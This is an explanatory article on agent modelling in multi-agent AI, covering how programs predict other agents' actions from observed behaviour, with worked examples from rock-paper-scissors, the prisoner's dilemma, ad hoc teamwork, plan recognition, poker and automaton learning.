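# Learning to model other agents from their observed behaviour

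## What a model of another agent is

Agent modelling is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to predict what another agent will do, want or believe from a record of its past behaviour. The older name, opponent modelling, stuck because much of the early work was on chess and other competitive games, as Albrecht and Stone explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018). The other agent may also be a non-opponent, such as the car in the next lane or a student whose misconceptions a tutoring program has to work out.

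A program can do without such a model if it plans for the worst case. Classic chess programs, for example, chose the move that would do best against a flawless opponent. This is safe, but real players have habits and blind spots, and from the 1980s onwards researchers argued that a program could do better by taking these into account.

### Agents, policies and the game they share

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, whether a program, a robot or a person. The ego agent is the one that builds a model of others and uses that model to choose its own actions. The modelled agent is the one whose behaviour the ego agent predicts.

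An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities for its next action. The policy gives action $a$ probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ after history $h$. A trajectory is the record of an interaction, with observations and actions in order, and the history $h^t$ is the trajectory up to step $t$. A policy can be as simple as "always play rock", or it can depend on the whole history.

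After each step an agent receives a reward, a single number, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the total return is $r^0 + \gamma r^1 + \gamma^2 r^2 + \dots$, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that find a policy with a high return by trial and error. The agent tries actions and shifts towards those that led to more reward.

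The usual mathematical description of a world with several agents in it is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. The textbook treatment by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of agents, and a set $S$ of states the world can be in
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$
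- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$

At every step, all the agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The world then moves to its next state, and each agent gets its own reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and joint action, though the agents' policies may use any amount of earlier history. For example, suppose two agents gather food on a grid. The state lists where each agent stands and which items remain, and some items are so heavy that both agents must lift at once. Whether "lift" is a good action for one agent can then depend on what the other does in the same step. In many settings, an agent sees only part of the state,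 which is called partial observability.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against, or together with, a given set of other policies. If $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies, then

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

There may be several policies that do equally well. What makes the idea useful is that once the others' policies are fixed, the ego agent no longer faces a game at all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the general construction: combine the shared environment with the other agents' policies, average over what they might see and do, and what remains is a personal environment for one agent. In the simplest case, with one other agent $j$ who looks only at the current state, the ego agent's own transition rule becomes

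$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j),$$

and ordinary single-agent methods apply from there. The trouble is that nobody hands the ego agent $\pi_j$. It sees only what $j$ has done.

### From history to prediction

Albrecht and Stone define an agent model as a function that takes some portion of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about some property of the modelled agent. This property is most often the agent's next action, in which case the model is an estimate $\hat\pi_j(a_j \mid h^t)$ of the agent's policy.

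A model of another agent can predict different things. In football, it could predict an action (a defender will step left), a class of behaviour (this is an aggressive side), a goal in the planning sense (the winger is heading for the far post) or a belief (the goalkeeper has not noticed the winger). It could also predict a future state, such as where everyone will stand in three seconds, without modelling the players' minds. Which of these helps depends on the task. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) contrasts rock-paper-scissors, where only the opponent's next move matters, with chess, where a strong player also needs to foresee the position several moves on.

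A prediction earns nothing until the ego agent acts on it. One way is to plan. Suppose $Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$ is the return the ego agent expects when it plays $a_i$ and the other plays $a_j$. It can then score each of its own actions by

$$AV_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)\, \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid h^t)$$

and take the highest. A planner that looks further ahead does the same thing over many steps, drawing the other agent's moves from the model as it imagines how play might go. If the model returns a class of behaviour instead, the ego agent can pick a strategy that it prepared earlier for that class.

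The alternative is to give the ego agent's policy the prediction, or an internal summary the prediction is based on, as an extra input and train the policy by reinforcement learning to use it. This needs no explicit planning step, and the summary need not be interpretable to humans, but the policy then depends on the model. MARLKIT, the software framework in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), treats agent models as an optional part that a designer can swap without changing the core of the agent, though a policy may need changes before it can use the predictions.

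### Rock-paper-scissors

The smallest useful example has one state, three actions, and a payoff of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose that over ten rounds the other player has shown rock 6 times, paper 3 times and scissors once. The simplest agent model turns those counts into probabilities:

$$\hat\pi_j(a_j) = \frac{C(a_j)}{\sum_{a'_j} C(a'_j)},$$

where $C(a_j)$ is the number of times the player has chosen $a_j$. The prediction for the next round is 0.6 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors, and the expected payoffs follow.

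| Ego agent plays | vs rock (0.6) | vs paper (0.3) | vs scissors (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.3 |

So the ego agent plays paper, adds the result to its counts and repeats.

Fictitious play, a procedure that George Brown published in 1951, uses this model. The modern version differs slightly from Brown's in the order in which players update their beliefs, as Berger (2005) pointed out. Fictitious play was used early on to compute equilibria, which are sets of policies in which each is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, two fictitious players both open with rock, then play paper three times, scissors five times, and then rock again, in runs that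 never look random. Yet the overall frequency of each action approaches one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge in every two-player game with finitely many actions where one side's gain is the other's loss.

As a model of a particular player, it relies on the strong assumption that the player draws every move from the same fixed distribution, regardless of what has just happened. A player who always plays whatever beats the ego agent's previous move violates this assumption. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) describes a program that follows this rule, "opponent-transition (+)", as one of a set of simple bots that played against people.

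If the counts are still 6, 3 and 1 and the ego agent played paper in round 10, paper is also its best move in round 11 under the frequency model. The other player answers the paper from round 10 with scissors, and the ego agent loses. The added scissors in the counts don't change the best move until round 15, so the ego agent loses rounds 12, 13 and 14 in the same way. In round 15 it switches to rock and wins, because the other player is still answering the paper from round 14. Then it starts losing with rock. If the ego agent repeats its last move whenever two moves look equally good, play settles into a permanent cycle of one win for every two losses, an average of minus one third per round.

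By then the model's frequencies are close to correct, since the other player does use each move a third of the time. But the model doesn't capture when each move is played. It also treats each round as a separate event, so it can't represent that playing paper now leads to scissors next.

Conditioning the counts on something in the history fixes this. An agent that uses a model of the form $\hat\pi_j(a_j \mid a_i^{t-1})$, with separate counts for each of its own previous moves, can win every round once it has seen this player respond to each move once. Other players require other conditions. The bot in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) keeps a count of three habits: staying with the same move as in the last round, upgrading to a stronger one (from rock to paper, say) and downgrading to a weaker one (from rock to scissors). It then counters whichever habit the modelled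 player has shown most often.

Tournament results suggest how much the conditioning is worth. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) ran 43 programs from two early-2000s competitions against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. One program, which uses a cruder method related to fictitious play, plays to beat the opponent's most frequent move. It lost 342 points per match on average, and 999 against its worst opponent. Uniformly random play scored about zero, as expected in theory, because it can neither exploit an opponent nor be exploited. The best program, Greenberg, gained 288 points per match on average. It extends an earlier winner that runs several predictors at once, including frequency counting and a search for earlier stretches of play that match the latest moves, and follows whichever strategy has done best so far.

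Conditioning on too much history makes learning too slow to be useful. Each round has nine possible outcomes, so ten rounds give $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, distinct situations. If a model keeps separate counts for each, the same situation will almost never come up twice. But too little history makes the predictions unreliable, so someone has to choose how much to include. For decades a designer made that choice, and might also write out a list of complete candidate policies (types) or a library of plans that the other agent could be following.

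### Networks in place of counts

A table of counts also gives no prediction for a situation that is missing from the data. Neural networks can address this. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes in small steps until the outputs fit the examples. Similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, so the network can make a reasonable prediction for a history that was not among those examples.

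A designer can train an agent model on recorded trajectories with a penalty of $-\log \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid h^t)$ for each action the modelled agent took. The penalty is about 0.5 if the model gave that action a probability of 0.6, and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of 0.1.

Many recent systems split the network into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the trajectory into an embedding, a short vector of numbers that represents the modelled agent's policy. The decoder makes the prediction from the embedding. Training adjusts both together, so the embedding has to keep the information required for the prediction. The decoder can be discarded after training. In the system of Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, for instance, the ego agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, z)$ receives its own observation $o_i$ and an embedding $z$, while the decoders are used only during training.

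### Modelling, imitating and training together

Agent modelling is easily confused with two related activities, the first of which is imitation. A network that predicts another agent's next action can also act by playing what it predicts. Training a network on recorded actions for this purpose is called behavioural cloning. The data and the penalty may be the same as for an agent model, but the output is used differently. For example, one of the 43 programs always plays rock, and the networks that Lanctot and colleagues trained predicted it correctly every time. An ego agent that played the predicted action would draw all 1,000 rounds against this program, while one that used the prediction to choose the best response, paper, would win them all.

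The other is training alongside other agents without explicitly predicting what they will do. An agent can learn by reinforcement against a partner, an opponent or a copy of itself, and the others affect its policy only through the rewards it collects. This can work well when it later meets the same agents, but does not by itself give it a way to assess an unfamiliar one. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, a learner that trained against a copy of itself and remembered the last ten rounds averaged a return of −0.5 against the 43 programs, about the same as playing at random. Another learner, which trained directly against those programs and had the extra task of identifying which one it was facing, averaged 258. This is not a controlled comparison, because the second learner had trained on the opponents it was scored against and also used a different algorithm.

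The distinction between modelling other agents and learning to coordinate without a model is not always clear. A policy with memory, trained against many different opponents, may come to track what kind of player it faces even if no part of it outputs a prediction. Albrecht and Stone still treat learning to coordinate without constructing models as separate from agent modelling. The separation is useful in practice because researchers can check an explicit prediction against what the other agent does next, whereas a policy's return depends both on how well it guesses about others and on everything else it has learned.

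## Hand-built assumptions and why each task had its own

Every agent model starts from a prior, which is what the method assumes about other agents before it observes the one in front of it. The frequency counter for rock-paper-scissors, for instance, assumes that each move is independent of the last. A prior is hand-engineered when a person wrote it for the task, rather than a program having learned it from data. Take a kitchen robot that has to work out what a cook will do next. Its designer could supply:

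- a list of types, such as one complete policy for a tidy cook and another for a hasty one
- hand-chosen input features, such as which appliance is nearest and what the cook last picked up, leaving out everything else
- a plan library, which is a stock of recipes broken down into steps
- a fixed set of goals, namely the dishes on the menu, with no recipes attached
- an assumed form of decision rule, such as "the cook weighs speed against mess", with only the weights left to learn

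Many systems combine several of these.

### Weighing a list of types

Type-based reasoning goes back to John Harsanyi, who in 1967 used types to describe games in which players have private information. The ego agent holds a list of types and a probability for each. If $P(\theta)$ is the probability of type $\theta$ at the start and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy it specifies, Bayes' rule gives the probability after history $h^t$:

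$$\Pr(\theta \mid h^t) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{\tau<t} \pi_\theta(a_j^\tau \mid h^\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\prod_{\tau<t} \pi_{\theta'}(a_j^\tau \mid h^\tau)}$$

Each type gains or loses credit according to how likely it made the modelled agent's actual moves.

Suppose there are two types of agent. The first cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round and the second with probability 0.3, and the ego agent starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. The modelled agent then cooperates, cooperates and defects. The probability of that sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the first type and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 under the second. Because the types started out equally likely, dividing each figure by their sum, 0.144, gives the updated probabilities, 0.5625 for the first type and 0.4375 for the second. The first type's probability had risen to 0.9 after two rounds, so a single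 defection reversed most of the increase. The forecast for the next round averages the two types' cooperation rates, weighted by these probabilities, which gives a 64 per cent chance of cooperation.

A type is a complete policy, so it predicts what the modelled agent will do even in situations that have not come up yet. If the right type is on the list, a few observations can be enough to plan a long way ahead.

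### One algorithm, three lists

That speed matters most in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with teammates it meets for the first time. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents an algorithm for this setting, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). HBA updates probabilities over a list of types that the user supplies, then looks ahead to find the action with the highest expected long-term payoff under those probabilities.

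HBA was tested on three tasks, with a new list of player types written for each. The first was a foraging game, in which players on a grid collect food items that may need several players to lift. The list for this game had four fixed rules, such as "go to the nearest food you can see" and "go to the visible food closest to the centre of all visible players". In the hardest version, HBA joined two players whose true types were not on the list. Some of these players could see only part of the grid, and others were learning algorithms. HBA still earned more than twice as much per time step as three general learning algorithms that started without types. It often mistook a learning player for one following a fixed rule, but this did little harm because the learners had come to behave much like those rules.

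The other two lists were for human players. At a public science exhibition in 2012, 427 visitors played 20-round matches of either the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain more in a single round by defecting. HBA had five types for this game, including a player who always cooperates and one who forgives a first defection. It had six for rock-paper-scissors, including a player who repeats a move until it loses. Copying the other player's last move was the only rule that appeared on both lists.

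HBA's win rate in rock-paper-scissors was 53.7 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for a rival that learned from counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, more than 28 per cent of HBA's matches settled into mutual cooperation for at least half of the last ten rounds, while none of the rival's did. The two earned about the same average payoff in each game, so HBA's advantage was in how often it won and how well both players did together.

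The algorithm was the same all three times, and only the lists of types changed with the task. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledged that writing these lists by hand would be cumbersome in complex domains. One response is to generate types automatically, as *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) did for its experiments with HBA, but even there the true type was always on the list.

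### When the true type is missing

Suppose the modelled agent in the two-type example actually cooperates 60 per cent of the time. The ego agent then becomes almost certain that it is facing the 0.3 type, even though 60 per cent is exactly halfway between the two types.

Each cooperation triples the odds in favour of the 0.9 type, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. Each defection multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.3 type by seven, because 0.7 is seven times 0.1. After ten rounds with six cooperations and four defections, the odds are about 3.3 to 1 for the 0.3 type. After a hundred rounds in the same proportion, they are about 150,000 to 1.

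The general measure here is relative entropy. For a true cooperation rate $p$ and a type with rate $q$, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the extra logarithmic penalty per round that the type pays compared with a perfect model. At $p = 0.6$ the 0.3 type pays 0.19 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the 0.9 type pays 0.31. The gap adds up round after round, and belief goes to the type with the smaller penalty.

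In this example, the forecast gets worse as evidence comes in. It starts at 0.6, which happens to be right because it is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, then falls to 0.44 after the ten rounds above and ends up at 0.3. A simple frequency count would have moved towards 0.6. If a joint task is worth attempting only with a partner who cooperates more than half the time, the ego agent would turn down a good partner with high confidence.

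Probabilities over a list of types only compare the types with each other. Albrecht and Stone point out that a type can end up with all the probability and still be badly wrong, as long as it gave some probability to every action that was observed. They suggest separate statistical tests that can reject a type, after which the agent can switch to a cautious default. Another option is to add one more type to the list, a model that learns from counts.

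A related weakness of Bayes' rule is that it permanently rules out a type if the modelled agent even once takes an action to which that type gave zero probability, however well the type predicts everything else. To avoid this, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added the probabilities that a type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them, usually with more weight on recent rounds. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) still multiplied, but in a way that prevents a single action from reducing a type's weight to zero. If a type gave the observed action probability $p$, they multiplied its weight by $1 - \eta(1 - p)$, where $\eta$ is at most 0.5.

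These choices matter a great deal when the list is wrong. With the 60 per cent cooperator and the same two types, the long-run results are:

| Update rule | Belief in the 0.9 type | Forecast (true rate 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0 | 0.30 |
| Adding probabilities, all rounds weighted equally | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Softened multiplication, $\eta = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.90 |

The softened rule settles on the opposite type from Bayes' rule, and its forecast is off by just as much. Adding works well here because it never settles on one type, but this makes its forecast less accurate when the list includes the player's true type. Against a player who cooperates 90 per cent of the time, its forecast levels off at about 0.72, while the other two rules reach 0.9.

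### PLASTIC and its features

The softened rule is part of PLASTIC, a method that reuses what an agent knows about earlier teammates. In the main test, four predators on a 20 × 20 grid try to surround a randomly moving prey. Barrett and colleagues wrote four predator types by hand. One type, for example, heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey, while another leaves the closest cell to whichever predator is furthest away. PLASTIC then controlled one of the four predators on teams that students had built for a class assignment, none of which matched the hand-written types.

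PLASTIC caught the prey 13.36 times per 500 steps on average, compared with 9.97 when the student's own predator stayed in the team. This gain is larger than the quality of the four types would suggest. They scored only 0.098 with these teams, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing evenly among the actions and 1 is perfect prediction. Some of the gain must be due to PLASTIC's planner, which searches ahead for good moves in a way that the students' programs may not have done. So the result shows that rough types can be good enough for planning, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the types and how much from the search.

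PLASTIC can also learn its types by fitting a decision tree to 50,000 steps of each earlier team's play. The tree predicts a predator's next move through a series of simple questions about the situation. With trees from 28 student teams, the prediction score for a 29th was 0.280, almost three times that of the handwritten types. But a person still chose the trees' 16 input features, which included the relative positions of the prey and the other predators, whether each cell beside the prey was occupied, and the predator's own last two moves. These features all make sense for this game, but few would in another.

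For simulated robot soccer, Barrett and colleagues stopped using handwritten teammates because it was hard to say what a representative set would be. They used seven existing RoboCup teams, most of which had taken years to develop. They also stopped planning with models of individual players, because the game was too complex to simulate well. Instead, PLASTIC learned one policy for playing with each earlier team and picked the policy for the team that most resembled the current one. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) reports that this version adapts poorly when a new team differs greatly from every team in its library.

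### Plan libraries and sets of goals

In plan recognition, the program predicts what an agent is trying to achieve and the steps it will take to get there. Albrecht and Stone explain that it usually does this with a plan library, which splits each goal, such as making a pasta dish, into smaller tasks like preparing the sauce and cooking the pasta. These split further, down to actions that an observer can see. The program keeps every goal whose plan contains all the observed actions in a permitted order. If the cook boils water, both pasta and tea remain possible. If the cook then chops garlic, the program rules out tea.

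The number of possible explanations can grow exponentially as plans get larger. Some programs therefore commit to one explanation early and backtrack if a later action contradicts it, while others attach probabilities to the alternatives. Even a program that identifies the correct plan may be unable to predict the next action, because the steps of a plan can often be done in several orders. Someone also has to write the library of plans, and the program can't recognise a cook's recipe if it isn't in the library.

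Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner removed the need for a library of plans in 2009. Their method needs only a description of what actions do and a set of possible goals, and an ordinary planning program works out the plans. A later version gives each goal a probability based on how far the observed actions stray from the most efficient way of reaching it. For example, suppose a person starts in a corridor, five steps from the kitchen on the left and four steps from the front door on the right, and takes three steps to the left. This fits the shortest route to the kitchen, but reaching the door would now take ten steps in total instead of four, so the kitchen is much more likely.

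The designer no longer has to foresee every plan, but must still list the goals and assume that the person acts more or less efficiently. Most plan recognition methods also assume that the person does not know anyone is watching, which is reasonable for a cook but not for an opponent who might bluff.

### Poker and assumed decision rules

Poker players see only their own cards and the public ones, so the natural unit for a model is the information set, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. The simplest poker models in Albrecht and Stone's survey count how often the opponent folds, calls or raises in each information set. Most information sets come up rarely, so the model's starting point matters. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2011) started with an equilibrium strategy for the whole game and gradually moved the model towards the frequencies they observed.

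One simple way to do this is to treat the starting strategy as a few imaginary hands. Say the equilibrium folds 40 per cent of the time in some situation, and the designer counts that as five hands with two folds. If the real opponent doesn't fold in any of the next five hands, the estimate drops to two in ten, or 20 per cent. Without the imaginary hands, the estimate would be zero after those five hands, and the ego agent would never bluff there again.

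Other poker models share information between situations. Darse Billings and colleagues (2004) grouped betting sequences at several levels of coarseness, so that observations of one hand informed predictions about similar hands, and they gave older observations less weight. Finnegan Southey and colleagues (2005) also tried a stronger assumption, that a player's decision rule follows a particular formula with a handful of adjustable numbers. They estimated those numbers from the observed hands. In the 1990s, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch did something similar for games like checkers. They assumed that the opponent searches a certain number of moves ahead and scores positions with a weighted sum of features, and their program estimated the search depth and the weights.

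A rule with five unknown numbers needs far less data than a table with thousands of entries. But if the real player doesn't follow the rule, no setting of the numbers will make the predictions right.

### Why each task had its own

Albrecht and Stone found that research on agent modelling had developed in separate communities, including those studying poker, automated negotiation, robot soccer, commercial video games and human users. Existing surveys of these fields cited few of the same works, even though similar ideas recurred across the fields. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) notes that many papers also address closely related problems under different names, such as "zero-shot coordination".

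The communities also needed different predictions. A negotiation program has to estimate how much the other side cares about price compared with delivery date. A program for the strategy game StarCraft may need to predict when the opponent will build its first units, and a soccer coach wants to know the formation. A model that outputs one of these is of little direct use to someone who needs another.

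Data about any one opponent is also scarce, so a model has to rely heavily on its designer's assumptions. In the exhibition matches of rock-paper-scissors, the rival program kept separate counts for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, which left it about two observations per outcome over 20 rounds. HBA's estimates suggest that visitors changed their way of playing every two or three rounds, although those estimates depend on its list of types.

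Domain structure can also help a model explain behaviour. A soccer player's run may look pointless on its own but make sense as part of a team move, so a model that represents roles and joint plans has fewer explanations to search through and may find a better one.

Albrecht and Stone set out the main assumptions that methods make about the modelled agent:

| Assumption | What it makes easier | Who breaks it |
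|---|---|---|
| It always does the same thing after the same history | Simple structures such as decision trees are enough | A player who randomises or makes mistakes |
| Its behaviour stays fixed | Old observations remain valid | A player who learns |
| The designer knows what its decisions depend on | The model can ignore the rest of the history | A player who reacts to something left out |
| It chooses independently of other agents | Each agent can have its own model | A team with a joint plan |
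| Its goals match, or conflict with, the ego agent's | Actions reveal more about intentions | An agent with an agenda of its own |

Methods also make assumptions about the environment, such as whether the ego agent can see everything that happens. In the survey's tables, only three of the 29 entries for methods that model an agent's policy from its actions allowed the agent's behaviour to change. All 18 entries for type-based reasoning assumed that the factors the modelled agent's decisions depend on were known.

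### How far the charge holds

In *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) criticised earlier agent modelling as largely task-specific and driven by hand-engineered domain knowledge, and proposed learning embeddings of policies instead.

The description fits plan libraries, poker formulas and lists of types, but it fits other earlier work less well. Fictitious play, for example, applies to any game with a finite set of actions. By 2005, a method by Steven Jensen and colleagues even chose automatically how much history to condition on. As Albrecht and Stone explain, it kept counts for every combination of recent events and used whichever combination gave the most certain prediction.

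Carmel and Markovitch also had a general method, one that does not depend on the particular game. They modelled the other player as a finite automaton, a machine with a small number of internal states, an action for each state, and rules for moving between states. A player who copies the ego agent's last move in the prisoner's dilemma needs only two states. Whenever the player does something the current automaton did not predict, the program revises it, looking for the smallest automaton that fits all the behaviour so far. The method assumes that the player never acts at random, so a single slip forces the program to add extra structure to explain it. Finding the smallest automaton is also an NP-complete problem, so the computation can become impractical.

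These general methods had a different weakness: they usually learned about each agent from scratch, so what they learned about one player didn't help with the next. Handwritten knowledge made up for this. HBA outdid a general counter over 20 rounds with just six simple rules, and PLASTIC needed only four rough types to help teams it had never met. Such knowledge can easily be worth the effort when observations are few and the designer understands the task.

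The criticism is fair to the extent that people built the priors by hand for each task. It is less fair to the algorithms, many of which would run on any task once someone had supplied the assumptions. PLASTIC had begun to learn its assumptions from earlier teammates, but only through features that a person had picked for that one game.

### What early deep learning kept

Deep networks removed the hand-built parts gradually. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He et al., 2016) trained one network to estimate the value of each action and another to form an internal representation of the opponent from past observations. One version combined several "expert" networks, each suited to a different kind of opponent, and a further network learned how much weight to give each. The paper presented the system as general-purpose, with no need to know the possible strategies in advance,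 and the system did eliminate the handwritten list of types. But *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the opponent network took hand-crafted features as input, so a designer still decided which aspects of the opponent's behaviour it could use.

Self Other-Modeling, which Roberta Raileanu and colleagues introduced in 2018, kept a fixed set of goals, such as the colours of coin in a coin-collecting game. The ego agent has a policy network whose inputs include its own goal and a guess at the other agent's. To improve the guess, it runs this network from the other agent's position and adjusts the guessed goal until the network gives a high probability to what the other agent did. This needs no separate model of the other agent, but it relies on the other agent acting much as the ego agent would with the same goal. A partner whose goal is outside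 the set is still represented as a mixture of the listed goals, and one that pursues a listed goal differently from the ego agent can appear to have another goal.

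## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal

Handwritten assumptions about another agent are often wrong, but observed behaviour alone can't replace them. Any finite history fits many different policies equally well, and those policies differ in situations that have not come up yet. No algorithm can choose between them from the history alone, so a prediction about a new situation must also rest on something else.

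The prisoner's dilemma shows how much of a partner's policy one match can leave unobserved. In a ten-round match, a partner that never randomises can still base each move on everything the ego agent has played so far. There is one possible sequence of ego moves before round 1, two before round 2, four before round 3, and so on up to 512 before round 10, which makes 1,023 situations. The partner's own earlier moves add no situations, because they follow from its policy and the ego agent's moves. One match reveals the partner's move in ten situations and leaves 1,013 open, so $2^{1013}$ policies fit the match. In any open situation, exactly half of these policies cooperate.

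An ego agent that tries to be neutral by giving every policy the same probability still has a prior, and that prior makes learning impossible. The full history never repeats, so every round is a new situation, and the agent's forecast is always 50 per cent, even after a hundred rounds of unbroken cooperation. The frequency counter learns only because it treats all rounds as alike.

The assumption can still be weak. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a standard result for a Bayesian predictor that assigns prior weight to a large class of possibilities, including agents that change as they learn. If the truth has prior weight $w$, the predictor's total loss has a ceiling proportional to $\log(1/w)$, however long the interaction lasts. With the logarithmic penalty, the predictor's loss exceeds a perfect model's by at most $\ln(1/w)$. For a weight of one in a million, that is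 13.8 nats. Equal weights on all $2^{1023}$ ten-round policies give a ceiling of 709 nats, which is useless because guessing at random for ten rounds loses only 6.9 nats.

### A test that can end cooperation

The ego agent's own behaviour can hide some differences between policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one partner might always cooperate. Another might play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the ego agent's previous move. A third might play "grim trigger", cooperating until the ego agent defects and then defecting forever.

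An ego agent that always cooperates sees the same history from all three strategies. Each strategy assigns probability 1 to the observed moves, so Bayes' rule leaves the strategies' probabilities unchanged, however many such rounds are played. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting.

Whether the ego agent should test its partner depends on the payoffs. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets 0, with a discount factor of 0.95. The ego agent tests its partner by defecting once, then cooperating in the next round while it watches the response. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the ego agent defects from then on. If the partner does retaliate, the ego agent cooperates once more to see whether the partner forgives, and gives up on cooperation if it doesn't.

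| Partner | Return from always cooperating | Return from testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 60 | 98.10 | +38.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 59.15 | −0.85 |
| Grim trigger | 60 | 22.15 | −37.85 |

If the three partners are equally likely, the test loses 0.2 on average. If unconditional cooperators are slightly more likely than grim triggers, it gains on average. Whether to test therefore depends entirely on the probabilities the ego agent assigned to the partners before the match.

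Carmel and Markovitch studied this trade-off in two papers. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) describes a program that models its opponent and tries out moves to learn from the replies, which significantly improved its results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998) replaces the program's single model with a probability distribution over several and scores each action by its long-run contribution to expected payoff. The table above shows the same calculation for three models. The calculation accounts for the risk of grim triggers only if they are among the ego agent's models.

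### Working out an automaton

All three partners are small when written as finite automata, the kind of model that Carmel and Markovitch used in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996). The unconditional cooperator needs one state, and the other two need two each. An automaton with a separate state for every round can fit any match, but it only stores the data. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that researchers therefore look for the smallest automaton that fits, hoping that a simpler machine will generalise better.

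This preference for small automata is also a prior, and it can mislead. After a match of unbroken cooperation, the smallest automaton that fits the observed moves is the one-state cooperator. An ego agent that trusted this model would start defecting, which is the worst thing it could do if the other agent were in fact a grim trigger.

Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits the observed behaviour is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Two moments in a match can share a state only if nothing that happened afterwards tells them apart, and the learner has to sort all the moments into as few states as possible without breaking this rule. The task is similar to colouring a graph with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points share a colour. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a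 single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) uses this connection to prove that the problem stays NP-complete even when the learner has only one uninterrupted run of a machine with two possible inputs and two possible outputs, which is what an ego agent gets from one match of the prisoner's dilemma.

This kind of hardness applies to the worst case. Dumitru and colleagues also list several kinds of data from which known algorithms find the smallest automaton in polynomial time. Researchers don't yet know whether a single run always allows a good approximation.

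A learner that can ask questions does much better. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 uses two kinds of question:

- a membership query, which asks how the machine responds to a chosen sequence of inputs
- an equivalence query, which proposes a complete automaton and gets back either a yes or an input on which the proposal is wrong

L* keeps a table of responses, with a row for each input sequence and a column for each possible continuation. It treats sequences with identical rows as leading to the same state. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) gives the guarantee that L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

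Two membership queries would be enough to tell the three partners apart. The ego agent asks what the partner plays after a single defection, and what it plays after a defection followed by a cooperation. The unconditional cooperator cooperates both times, tit-for-tat defects and then cooperates, and the grim trigger defects both times. Each query starts a fresh match, so asking doesn't affect later play. In a real match, the ego agent would have to defect to get the first answer, and a grim trigger would then defect for the rest of the match.

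A real match also has no teacher to confirm that the final model is right. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts Edward Moore's proof that membership queries alone are never enough to confirm this. For example, a partner who first defects in round 1,000 looks like a cooperator in every shorter test. Knowing an upper limit on the number of states solves the problem in principle, but the number of queries can grow exponentially with that limit.

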